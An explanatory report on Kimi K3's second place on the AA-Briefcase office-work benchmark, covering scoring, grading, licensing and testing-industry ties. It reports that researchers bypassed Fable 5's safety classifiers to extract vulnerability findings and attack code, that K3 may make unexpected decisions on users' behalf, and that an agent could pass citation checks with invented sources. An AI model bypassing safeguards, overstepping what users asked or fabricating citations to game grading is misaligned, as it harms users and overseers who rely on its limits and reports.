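# Kimi K3 on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of AI office work

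## Kimi K3 and the July 2026 result

On 21 July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had placed second on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of AI office work. The benchmark has 91 private tasks, in which a model must work through large, messy collections of company files to produce a spreadsheet, presentation or other business document. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the model at 1543 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). Two other Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 (1388) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1347), scored lower. Moonshot's previous-generation model, Kimi K2.6, scored 816.

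K3 did worse on price and speed. A task cost $10.57 on average, more than with Opus 4.8, and took 56.4 minutes, about two and a half times as long as with Fable 5.

### Agents, tokens and Elo

AA-Briefcase tests each model as an agent that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a command line for searching folders, running calculations and writing files. In each step, called a turn, the model reads everything so far, then writes a reply or calls a tool. K3 averaged 83 turns per task.

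Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers charge by the token. An agent rereads its whole record at every turn, so eventually most of its input is text it has already received. Developers charge less for this repeated text, called cached input. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists prices per million tokens of $3 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Rereading a 100,000-token record therefore costs 3 cents from the cache and 30 cents without it.

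The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess based on head-to-head results. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. On the chess scale, a player d points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games. If Artificial Analysis uses the same scale, K3 would win about 46 of 100 comparisons against Fable 5 and about 76 of 100 against Opus 4.8. These figures are only a rough guide, because the headline score is not purely head-to-head. According to Artificial Analysis' launch article of 18 June, *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), it combines two ratings from head-to-head comparisons with the share of pass-or-fail checks that a model's files satisfy.

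The scores also change slightly over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) first published K3's score on 17 July, as 1547. By 23 July it was 1548, the figure given in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card (the technical summary that accompanies a model's files).

| Model | Developer | Elo, 21 July | Elo, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1574 | 1583 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1543 | 1548 |
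| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1501 | 1495 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 1388 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1347 | 1354 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – | 1260 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 1158 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 816 | – |

Some movement is normal, since an Elo rating depends on the whole pool of models and on which comparisons have been made. Scores shifted by up to nine points in two days, but the order of the models did not change. Shifts of that size make the 31-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 look modest, but they are too small to erase K3's lead of nearly 200 points over Opus 4.8.

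### The model and its release

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Asia). MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* linked the launch to a sell-off in technology shares. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington and warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model does real work.

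K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only a small part of them at a time. Nearly every layer has 896 parallel blocks, or "experts", and for each token the model selects 16 of them, in addition to two that process every token. As a result, 104 billion parameters are active per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), the official technical report dated 27 July. This figure replaces the estimate of 50 billion in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article published before the report.

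K3's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is about one million tokens. A standard language model needs a lot of computation for long inputs because it compares each new token with every earlier one. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses a method that Moonshot named Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model reads. In an experimental Moonshot model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75 percent and made output up to six times faster at inputs of a million tokens. K3's time per task was still among the longest on AA-Briefcase, though the design may have helped on tasks with hundreds of files.

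K3 accepts text and images but outputs only text. It always reasons before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. At launch the default was "max", and Moonshot promised to add "low" and "high" later. The AA-Briefcase score is for the "max" setting. At a lower setting, K3 might well be faster and cheaper, with some loss of quality.

Moonshot claimed less for K3 than the AA-Briefcase ranking would support. Its launch announcement said that K3's overall performance still trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the gap. It also warned of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction. This is a drawback in office work, where instructions are often ambiguous. Moonshot also warned that quality can become very unstable if the software running the agent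 doesn't return all of K3's earlier reasoning to it at every turn, because K3 was trained with all of that reasoning included.

When the result appeared, K3 was not yet an open-weights model. A model's weights are its parameters, stored as files, and a company that releases them lets anyone with enough hardware run or customise the model privately, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. On 21 July K3 was available only through Moonshot's own services, and Artificial Analysis tested it through Moonshot's paid API, which lets other software use the model. The 56.4 minutes therefore partly reflect the speed of Moonshot's servers that week.

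Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the last day of the period it had promised. They take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on a linked group of at least 64 AI chips, so in practice only cloud providers and large organisations can run them. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter that day, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so competition among hosts had not yet made the model cheaper.

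The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository on the hosting site Hugging Face, permits anyone to use, modify, share and sell copies of the model free of charge, with two conditions for larger businesses:

- A business that sells access to the model itself, for instance through an API, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.
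- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition covers purely internal use, such as a company running K3 on its own files for its own staff, or use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison pointed out that Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 had only the display rule. He also gave Moonshot credit for using the term "open weight" rather than "open source", which would promise fewer restrictions.

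### Who ran the test

Artificial Analysis measures AI models, the cloud services that host them and the chips they run on. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it as a side project in 2023 and launched the website in January 2024. Its best-known measure is the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In July 2026, K3 ranked third on the index with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. It ranked second on AA-Briefcase.

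In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview from January, the founders said that businesses pay for subscriptions to reports on choosing and deploying AI, and that some companies, including AI developers, pay for private benchmarking. They said nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboards, and Cameron said "you can't pay us for better results". However, a developer on the leaderboard may also be a customer. Artificial Analysis names among its investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who provided its seed funding, as well as Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo and Shawn Wang. Wang, who goes by swyx, was also the podcast's interviewer, so he has a financial interest in the company the podcast praises.

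Artificial Analysis also has working ties to the industry. *ITBench-AA* (2026) presents a benchmark for IT operations that Artificial Analysis built with IBM. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cybersecurity alliance whose partners include IBM and NVIDIA, a chip company that also develops models Artificial Analysis scores. The tie most relevant to the July ranking is with Anthropic, which gave Artificial Analysis access to Fable 5 before its public release.

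A developer that gives early access could put a better model behind the private connection than the one it sells. Hill-Smith said in the interview that his company guards against this by rerunning the tests from accounts that developers cannot trace to it. He was more worried that developers work towards whatever a popular benchmark measures. Moonshot had little opportunity to tune K3 for AA-Briefcase, because the benchmark was four weeks old when K3 came out and its tasks are private. If the working ties did bias the ranking, the pre-release work with Anthropic gives more reason to suspect a bias towards Fable 5 than towards K3.

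### Fable 5, its fallback and its absence in June

Fable 5 may not have produced all of the work behind its 1574 points. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of trusted partners. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for potentially dangerous work in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 does not answer requests that a classifier flags.

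According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, a tester who uses the API can then either score the refusal as a failure or switch on a fallback, which sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. A score "with fallback" thus combines results from two models and approximates what a customer with the same setting would get. Moonshot's model card labels its Fable 5 column, including the AA-Briefcase score, "with fallback".

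The choice affects scores a lot in some subjects and very little in others. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 by both methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model got 93.18 percent with fallback and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered its score by about a fifth of a point.

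Office work seems to belong with the second case. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. The rate was 2 percent on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks and the most similar of these benchmarks to AA-Briefcase. If the rate on AA-Briefcase is similar, the fallback barely changed Fable 5's score. Any effect probably lowered it, since Opus 4.8 scores more than 200 points below Fable 5 on this benchmark.

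Three days after the release, customers lost access to Fable 5, as Anthropic recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that demonstrated an attack. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company wrote that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic acknowledges also flags more harmless coding requests.

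Fable 5 already held first place on AA-Briefcase when Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark on 18 June, during the suspension. The files behind that ranking presumably date from before 12 June, so unless Artificial Analysis repeated the test in July, K3 was compared with a slightly different version of Fable 5 from the one then on sale. The difference is probably minor for this kind of work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returning model scored roughly 10 points lower on a software engineering benchmark and about the same on professional-services tasks. The model was also easier to obtain by the time of the K3 result, since Anthropic included it in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions from 20 July, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*.

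Fable 5's absence also matters in a dispute over where K3's abilities came from. On 22 July, the day after the AA-Briefcase post, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5, or training on the American model's outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites experts who doubted this, such as Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who thought there had been too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. The dates support his view, since the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's launch.

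## How AA-Briefcase sets and runs a task

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four simulated company projects, one each in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Each project runs over several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. The files to hand in, called deliverables, include financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

### The projects and their files

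The four projects have nearly 2,000 source files between them by Artificial Analysis's own count, though the company often advertises "thousands". Some are exports containing many messages, and the company counts more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 messages from the workplace chat service Slack. The other files include spreadsheets, interview transcripts, market research, app-store pages and board papers. Some are real documents, some are altered versions of real ones, and the test's makers wrote others from scratch.

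A single task can involve hundreds of these files. They often contradict one another, so an agent that finds two figures for the same quantity has to work out which one to trust. Some requirements appear only in the source files, so an agent that reads the task description carefully but skims the source files can produce tidy output that misses part of the job.

Industry experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy developed the tasks over several months. Artificial Analysis does not name the experts, but says they came from companies including Google and the consultancies McKinsey & Company and Boston Consulting Group. Their experience is a good reason to expect realistic tasks, though outsiders cannot check this by comparing the tasks with real projects.

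Artificial Analysis has published a fifth project as a demonstration, and its results do not count towards any model's score. The project covers due diligence, the investigation an investor makes before buying into a company. In the sample published with the launch article, the deliverable is a market overview, submitted as a PDF with the LaTeX source file used to typeset it.

### One run, step by step

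Artificial Analysis describes the procedure on its methodology page. The page covers version 1.1 of the benchmark, from September 2026, but the company says this version changed only how it calculates Elo ratings, so K3 presumably worked under the same rules in July.

Every model runs inside the same harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Artificial Analysis built this harness, called Stirrup, and released it as open source. The company wrote in its launch post, *Stirrup* (2025), that it had studied leading agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that Stirrup lets the model decide how to approach a task instead of imposing a fixed sequence of steps. Using the same harness makes the models easier to compare, but the July score is for K3 in Stirrup, and K3 might do better or worse in Moonshot's own products.

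Artificial Analysis starts each run by telling the model in writing that it is doing one task within a longer workplace project, has up to 500 steps, and must hand in its deliverables at the end. The model then gets overviews of the project and the week, the task description, and a list of the exact file names to submit.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated Linux environment hosted by the company E2B. One folder holds material for the whole project and another holds documents for the current week. Both are read-only, so the agent has to copy a file into its own workspace before editing it. The sandbox has no internet access, and the agent is warned not to look for a way around the block. It has only the files and what it learned in training, whereas agents on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' other main test of office work, can browse the web. All models start from the same material,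 but the test leaves out the online research that a human analyst would often do.

The main tool runs code and shell commands. A second tool lets the agent view images if its model can process them, as K3 can. The agent writes short programs that read the source files, do the calculations and build the spreadsheet or slides, rather than clicking through Excel or PowerPoint as an office worker would. These programs use software already in the sandbox, such as Python and the office suite LibreOffice. The agent can then turn a finished slide into an image and check it for problems such as overlapping text.

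Models divide their effort differently. In June, Fable 5 viewed images about 21 times per task, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 60 calls to run scripts or calculations. Each command can run for up to 20 minutes and starts afresh, so a change of folder does not carry over to the next command. Files do carry over, so an agent on a long job has to save its intermediate results.

Stirrup adds the result of each tool call to the record of the run, so the record can outgrow the model's context window on a long run. According to *Core Concepts*, a guide to Stirrup by Artificial Analysis, Stirrup by default summarises the record once it fills 70 percent of the window. For K3, that would be roughly 700,000 tokens. AA-Briefcase may use a different setting, since it raises Stirrup's default limit of 30 turns to 500.

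Summaries could be a particular problem for K3, because Moonshot has warned about missing earlier reasoning. But K3's high score suggests that any such problem was limited in July.

The 500-turn limit probably had little effect on K3 either. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 83 turns per task, or about 7,550 across all 91 tasks, so at most 15 runs could have reached the limit. The average does not show how long a typical run was, because a few very long runs can raise it. Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab’s Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026) reports that Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, had a mean of 81 turns but a median of only 49.

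To finish, the agent calls a tool with a short summary of its work and the location of each deliverable. The software checks that a file exists at each location. Graders don't mark anything the agent leaves out of this call. The agent can also abandon the task and give a reason, but the instructions reserve this for impossible tasks and include the line "Do not use it to escape difficulty." Graders mark the submitted files against pass-or-fail checks and compare them with other models' files.

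Nobody answers questions during a run. If the task is unclear, the agent has to choose an interpretation and note its assumptions in the final summary. This may suit K3, given the "excessive proactiveness" that Moonshot warned about. In an office, guessing instead of asking can waste a day of work, but the AA-Briefcase score doesn't show whether a model would have asked if it could.

### Separate runs within a shared project

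The tasks in a project build on one another from week to week, but each is a separate run, so an agent starting a task in week four does not have the files it submitted in week three. When a task depends on earlier work, Artificial Analysis may give every model the same "base-case" files, which are reference versions of the earlier deliverables.

Reference files make the scores easier to interpret. Suppose a model gets a sales forecast wrong in week one. If it had to carry its own files forward, the error could spoil every later budget and presentation that used the forecast, and the model would lose points for the same mistake many times. With reference files, it loses points for the mistake only once.

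In a real project, people have to live with their earlier mistakes. AA-Briefcase does not test whether an agent would notice in week three that its forecast was wrong, or whether it would stick to the assumptions it made at the start. Artificial Analysis calls the projects "long-horizon", and the tasks are long by the standards of AI benchmarks. But K3 earned its 1543 points on 91 separate jobs, so the result is weak evidence about how it would handle a six-week project alone. Artificial Analysis writes that models "currently" work this way, so it may be planning a continuous version.

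### Private tasks

Artificial Analysis keeps the instructions, source files and grading checks for all 91 tasks private. Questions from a public test can end up in training data, and a model may then do well by recalling answers it has seen. Developers can also keep adjusting their prompts and settings on a public test until the score goes up. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it doubled the share of private test material in its Intelligence Index to 40 percent in September to prevent such gaming. It added AA-Briefcase to the index at the same time.

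The tasks are private, so K3 is unlikely to have memorised them, but testing a model can expose them to its developer. Artificial Analysis tested K3 through Moonshot's API, so the instructions and any file contents that K3 read passed through Moonshot's servers. A developer could in principle save this text and use it to develop its next model. Nothing suggests that Moonshot did so, and it would not have received the grading checks this way. The risk grows as a benchmark ages and developers submit successive models.

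Because the test is kept secret, outsiders cannot check it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate language models, describes a trade-off between open benchmarks, which are transparent and easy to reproduce, and closed ones, which protect the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) also warns that a private company running hidden tests may have a conflict of interest if it does business with the developers it evaluates. That concern applies here, since AI developers can be customers of Artificial Analysis.

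The other risk is that an evaluator that also supplies training data will favour models trained on it, because the same experts' preferences shape both the data and the test. This seems less relevant to Artificial Analysis, whose known business is reports and benchmarking.

Artificial Analysis has published the prompts, the harness and the demonstration project, among other parts of its method. Outside researchers can use these to study how the test works, but not to find badly worded tasks or wrong answers in the real test. In September, the company corrected such faults in AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long documents, whose answer key contained errors and ambiguities. A faulty check on AA-Briefcase would probably lower most models' scores by about the same amount, so I expect hidden errors to distort the absolute scores more than the ranking.

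### One attempt per task

Each model attempts each AA-Briefcase task once. Artificial Analysis has each model do every task three or five times on several of its other agent tests. Connection failures do not use up the attempt, because the company retries automatically up to 30 times.

Repeats matter because an agent's performance on the same task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a study of agents using business software, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 out of 1 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. The paper attributes such swings to the number of decisions in a complex task, since a small early difference can change the rest of the run. AA-Briefcase tasks involve hundreds of files and dozens of turns, which create many opportunities for runs to diverge.

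Over a whole benchmark, good and bad luck partly cancel out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. A set-up's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run.

If a model's score on each task typically varies by 20 percentage points between runs (an assumed standard deviation), and luck on one task is independent of luck on another, its average over AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks varies by roughly 20 / √91, or about 2.1 points. The difference between two equally variable models varies by about 3 points. Repeating the test with both models could therefore reverse a narrow lead, but probably not a wide one.

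The small Elo changes between 21 and 23 July do not show how large this effect is, because K3's original files were probably still in use.

A single attempt also reveals little about reliability. A model that does every task fairly well can get the same average as one that alternates between excellent and useless work, although most offices would much prefer the first. Artificial Analysis does measure consistency on AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test with 80 tasks, where a model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends running each task several times and reporting both how often an agent succeeds every time and how often it succeeds at least once.

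Cost may be one reason AA-Briefcase doesn't do this. A single pass with K3 cost about $960, at $10.57 per task, so five would have cost about $4,800 before grading.

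## Evidence from pass-or-fail checks

Each AA-Briefcase task has a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail checks. Each check tests whether the deliverable follows the instructions, meets a requirement hidden in the source files, uses the right evidence or reaches the right conclusion. A model's rubric pass rate is the share of checks its deliverables satisfy. K3's rate was 51 percent in July, second to Fable 5's 56 percent.

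Unlike an Elo rating, a pass rate doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool. It can change only if someone reruns the tasks or regrades the files.

### How an AI model grades a check

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model grades each check separately, using the task instructions, the text of the check and the contents of the submitted files. It must answer pass or fail and give a short reason based on what is or isn't in the files. A check fails if any required element is missing, materially wrong or unsupported. For example, a budget with only two of three required cost lines would fail.

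The grader is not given the source files, so it has to rely on the check to judge whether a figure is right. For example, if two emails give different launch dates and the later email is correct, the check can include the correct date, and the grader only has to look for that date in the submitted plan.

This works less well for claims that no check covers. Artificial Analysis tells the grader not to fail a check merely because it can't open a cited source, and to judge citations on whether they are present, specific and well formed. An agent could therefore pass a check that requires a citation by inventing a convincing one. The company is stricter on a legal test it runs with the legal AI company Harvey. According to its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the graders compare each deliverable with the source documents, and a material hallucination (an invented fact that matters to the task)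 reduces the credit to zero. K3's 51 percent on AA-Briefcase measures how much of the required content was in its files, but is little help in judging what K3 may have made up elsewhere in them.

The list of material for the grader also leaves out the agent's closing summary. If an agent explains an unusual reading of the task only in that summary, the explanation probably doesn't help it.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the grading. Artificial Analysis assigns each check to one of them, which alone grades that check for every competitor. *What is AA-Briefcase?* (Kira, 2026), a blog post for the customer-service software company eesel, listed the same three models in June, so they very probably graded K3's work in July.

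A judge that is too strict about a check is probably too strict with every model, so the differences between pass rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. But no second judge can correct a mistake. Moonshot has no model on the panel, so K3 doesn't benefit if the judges favour their own developers' models.

### K3's pass rate

In its July article, Artificial Analysis gave pass rates for four models:

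| Model | Rubric pass rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |

The article has no figure for Opus 4.8 or K2.6, but both must be below 51 percent, since only Fable 5 scored higher than K3. K3's Elo gain of 727 points over K2.6 almost certainly reflects a much higher pass rate, though the size of the difference can't be calculated from the Elo scores.

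Luck could account for the gap between K3 and Fable 5. If scores on a single task vary by 20 percentage points between runs, as assumed earlier, two equally good models would end up at least 5 points apart about one time in 11. They would end up at least 8.7 points apart, the gap between K3 and Sonnet 5, only about one time in 300. If scores on a single task vary by 30 points, an 8.7-point gap would appear one time in 20. K3's lead over Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the checks is therefore fairly secure, but K3 might well draw level with Fable 5 if the test were repeated.

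GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 are half a point apart on the checks but 113 points apart in the headline Elo, which also reflects analysis and presentation. So a model can rank well above another without getting more of the required content right.

K3 had the second-highest pass rate for only three days. On 24 July Artificial Analysis published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* lists its pass rates as 58 percent at "max" effort, 57.2 percent at "xhigh" and 56 percent at "high". Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the model's gains mainly to its pass rate and analytical quality, and describes a smaller improvement in presentation over Opus 4.8. This suggests that Opus 4.8 passed considerably fewer checks.

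Even Opus 5 failed more than 40 percent of the checks, and raising its effort from "high" to "max" added only two points. These results are hard to judge because Artificial Analysis gave no pass rate for human professionals in its launch or July article. The rubrics may be so demanding that a good consultant would also fail many checks.

### Passing half the checks and finishing half the tasks

K3's pass rate of 51 percent measures checks passed, so it doesn't show how many of the 91 tasks K3 finished. A model could reach about that rate by passing every check on 46 tasks and none on the other 45, which would give an office 46 pieces of work ready to use. It could also pass about half the checks on every task, and then somebody would have to correct all 91.

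The June results were much closer to the second case. Fable 5 had the highest pass rate at launch, but Artificial Analysis found that it passed every check on only 3 percent of tasks, about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. If Fable 5's overall rate was already about 56 percent in June, roughly 94 percent of its score came from tasks on which it failed at least one check.

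The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* presented the 3 percent figure as evidence that even the best model fails at realistic knowledge work. That reading is harsh, because the figure treats a financial model that fails one of 20 checks the same as an empty folder. The failed check might concern a wrong total or a missing label, and Artificial Analysis's description of the method doesn't mention weighting checks by importance. The company also counts the tasks on which a model passes at least 80 percent of the checks, which is probably a better measure of work that needs only light correction.

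Full passes are rare partly because a model must pass every check in a task. If a task has ten checks and a model has an independent 51 percent chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. With 20 checks, the chance would be about one in 700,000.

Fable 5's results show that real checks are not independent. It passed 56 percent of checks. If checks were independent and each task had ten of them, which is a guess, Fable 5 would pass every check on about one task in 330. It did so about ten times as often.

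One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks were easy, with a 90 percent chance of passing each check, and half were hard, with a 12 percent chance, the average would still be 51 percent. But the model would pass all ten checks on about 35 percent of the easy tasks, or about 17 percent of all tasks.

Checks on the same task also tend to pass or fail together. For example, whether an agent gets the revenue forecast, profit margin and final recommendation right may depend on whether it finds the spreadsheet with the current prices. An agent that submits nothing fails every check on the task.

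In June, Artificial Analysis reported the share of tasks that models fully passed, but its July article gave no such figure for K3. K3's pass rate was five points below Fable 5's, so its share of fully passed tasks was probably also in the low single digits. The share could be higher if K3's passes were concentrated in fewer tasks.

K3's results on two other tests that require a model to meet every criterion also suggest a low figure. Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 5.3 percent on the Harvey legal test. Each task's score on that test is the share of three judges who find every criterion met, or zero if there is a material hallucination. K3 scored 22.0 percent on GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI with about 13 criteria per task. The legal test is the better guide to AA-Briefcase because both require finished documents, while GDP.pdf requires a written answer about a long PDF. However,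 the legal test is stricter than AA-Briefcase because of its rule on hallucinations.

### Where models lose checks

For the launch article, Artificial Analysis also examined why models fail. These findings predate K3, so they are only indirect evidence about its errors. The company sorted models into three groups by overall pass rate: at least 30 percent, 15 to 30 percent, and below 15 percent. K3's pass rate of 51 percent would put it in the top group.

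Weaker models most often failed at basic execution. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable deliverables, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often produced a usable file that left out some requirements, including some stated in the task and others scattered across the source files. Incorrect or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common in all three groups.

These figures are percentages of each group's own failures. Missed requirements can therefore make up a larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak model's, even if the strong model misses fewer requirements, because it avoids cruder mistakes.

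The change affects how much work a human reviewer has to do. A missing file is easy to spot, but a reviewer has to know about an old email to notice that a polished board presentation ignores a condition in it. If K3 fails in the same way as the June leaders, checking its work properly could require much of the reading that using it was meant to avoid.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the current leaderboard page, compares models' pass rates for Excel, PowerPoint, PDF, Word and other files. It colours each file type on its own scale, from red for the lowest score to green for the highest. The colours show which models lead on each file type, but even the leader's pass rate could be low. They therefore don't show whether K3 is better at spreadsheets or at slides.

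Artificial Analysis also measured how pass rates change with the number of files a model has to use. For each check, it identified the smallest set of source files a model must read to pass. Some checks require none, because the prompt contains all the information needed. The top group passed about 55 percent of these checks, but only about 40 percent of those that required five or more files. The weaker groups' pass rates fell more steeply.

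A drop from 55 to 40 percent is a loss of just over a quarter. If a model had an independent 6 percent or so chance of missing or misusing each file, that would produce the same loss over five files. Strong models may thus handle most individual files well and still fail many checks that combine them. But the number of files may not be the only cause, because a check that draws on five files may also involve a longer calculation or figures that contradict one another.

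The strongest models' 55 percent pass rate is perhaps the more surprising figure, because these checks require no searching. Better file search alone might raise the pass rate on checks with many files to about the same level, but it wouldn't fix the errors that models make when they already have all the information. K3's large context window would likewise help with only part of the problem.

K3's 51 percent pass rate is an average over checks that depend only on the prompt and checks that depend on many files. If K3 follows the June pattern, its pass rate is above 51 percent on the first kind and below 51 percent on the second. A company that wants K3 to combine information from emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes could then expect a pass rate somewhat below 51 percent.

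## Evidence from head-to-head comparisons

The pass-or-fail checks cover only what the test's makers thought to list. For the rest of the score, Artificial Analysis uses pairwise comparisons, in which an AI judge sees two models' deliverables for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. K3 matched Fable 5 on analysis, but its files looked less professional than GPT-5.6 Sol's and slightly less professional than Opus 4.8's.

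### What the judges compare

Each task has two sets of comparisons, both using criteria specific to the task. For analytical quality, the judge decides which deliverable is more thorough, rigorous and well supported. For presentation, it decides which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis wrote in its launch article that the combined grading exposes work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned.

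Suppose two agents prepare a budget presentation. One tests how the budget would change if sales fell, but crams the results into a plain table. The other makes clear charts but runs no such test. The first should win on analysis and the second on presentation, even if both pass the same checks.

Artificial Analysis describes its procedure in more detail for GDPval-AA. There, the judge sees the files labeled "Submission A" and "Submission B", in random order and without the models' names. The judge also receives the task's reference files, and software converts documents into both text and images so that the judge can see the layout. AA-Briefcase probably hides the models' names too, but Artificial Analysis does not say whether its pairwise judges receive the source files, which can number in the hundreds per task. A judge without them could prefer a confidently written analysis based on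 the wrong figures. The checks partly guard against this because they contain the right figures.

### From judgments to ratings

The chess formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)), gives the share of comparisons a model should win, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Software calculates the ratings by finding the numbers that make the observed results most probable. If there were only two models and one won 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be 147 points. With dozens of models, the ratings must fit all the results at once, so K3's rating also depends on how its opponents did against everyone else.

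The 400 in the formula is a convention that a company could change, but two results from GDPval-AA indicate that Artificial Analysis uses it. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that a lead of nearly 150 points implied a win rate of about 70 percent, and the formula gives 70.3 percent for 150 points. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890 and an implied win rate of about 67 percent. An online encyclopedia article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, lists its closest rival, GPT-5.5, at 1769, and the formula gives 66.7 percent for that 121-point gap. The company very likely uses the same scale for AA-Briefcase.

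Applied to the headline scores of 21 July, the formula gives these results:

| Comparison | Gap in Elo | Expected result per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 against K3 | 31 | 54–46 |
| K3 against GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 56–44 |
| K3 against Sonnet 5 | 155 | 71–29 |
| K3 against Opus 4.8 | 196 | 76–24 |

The gaps at the top are small. K3 should lose to Fable 5 only slightly more often than it wins.

No judge decides which deliverable is better overall, so these are not literal win rates. The headline score combines the two kinds of judged comparison with "synthetic" matches, which Artificial Analysis creates from the pass-or-fail results and in which software picks the winner by a fixed rule. The company doesn't spell out the rule, but the simplest version would give the win to the model that passed more of a task's checks. If K3 passed 12 of 20 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 9, for example, K3 would win.

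Under such a rule, a lead of one check counts as much as a lead of ten. A model that is slightly ahead on most tasks could get a higher rating than one that is far ahead on a few, even if their overall pass rates are equal. K3's 51 percent pass rate therefore doesn't convert directly into Elo points.

A model can also lead on the combined score but trail on one of its components. K3 is 196 points ahead of Opus 4.8 overall but 21 points behind it on presentation. Opus 4.8 should therefore win about 53 of 100 presentation comparisons against K3, even though the overall split in the table is 76–24 in K3's favor. The overall gap is of little use to a company that mainly wants attractive slides.

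### K3's analysis and presentation

Artificial Analysis published only some of the separate ratings in July:

| Model | Analytical quality Elo | Presentation Elo | AA-Briefcase Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1744 | – | 1574 |
| Kimi K3 | 1754 | 1471 | 1543 |
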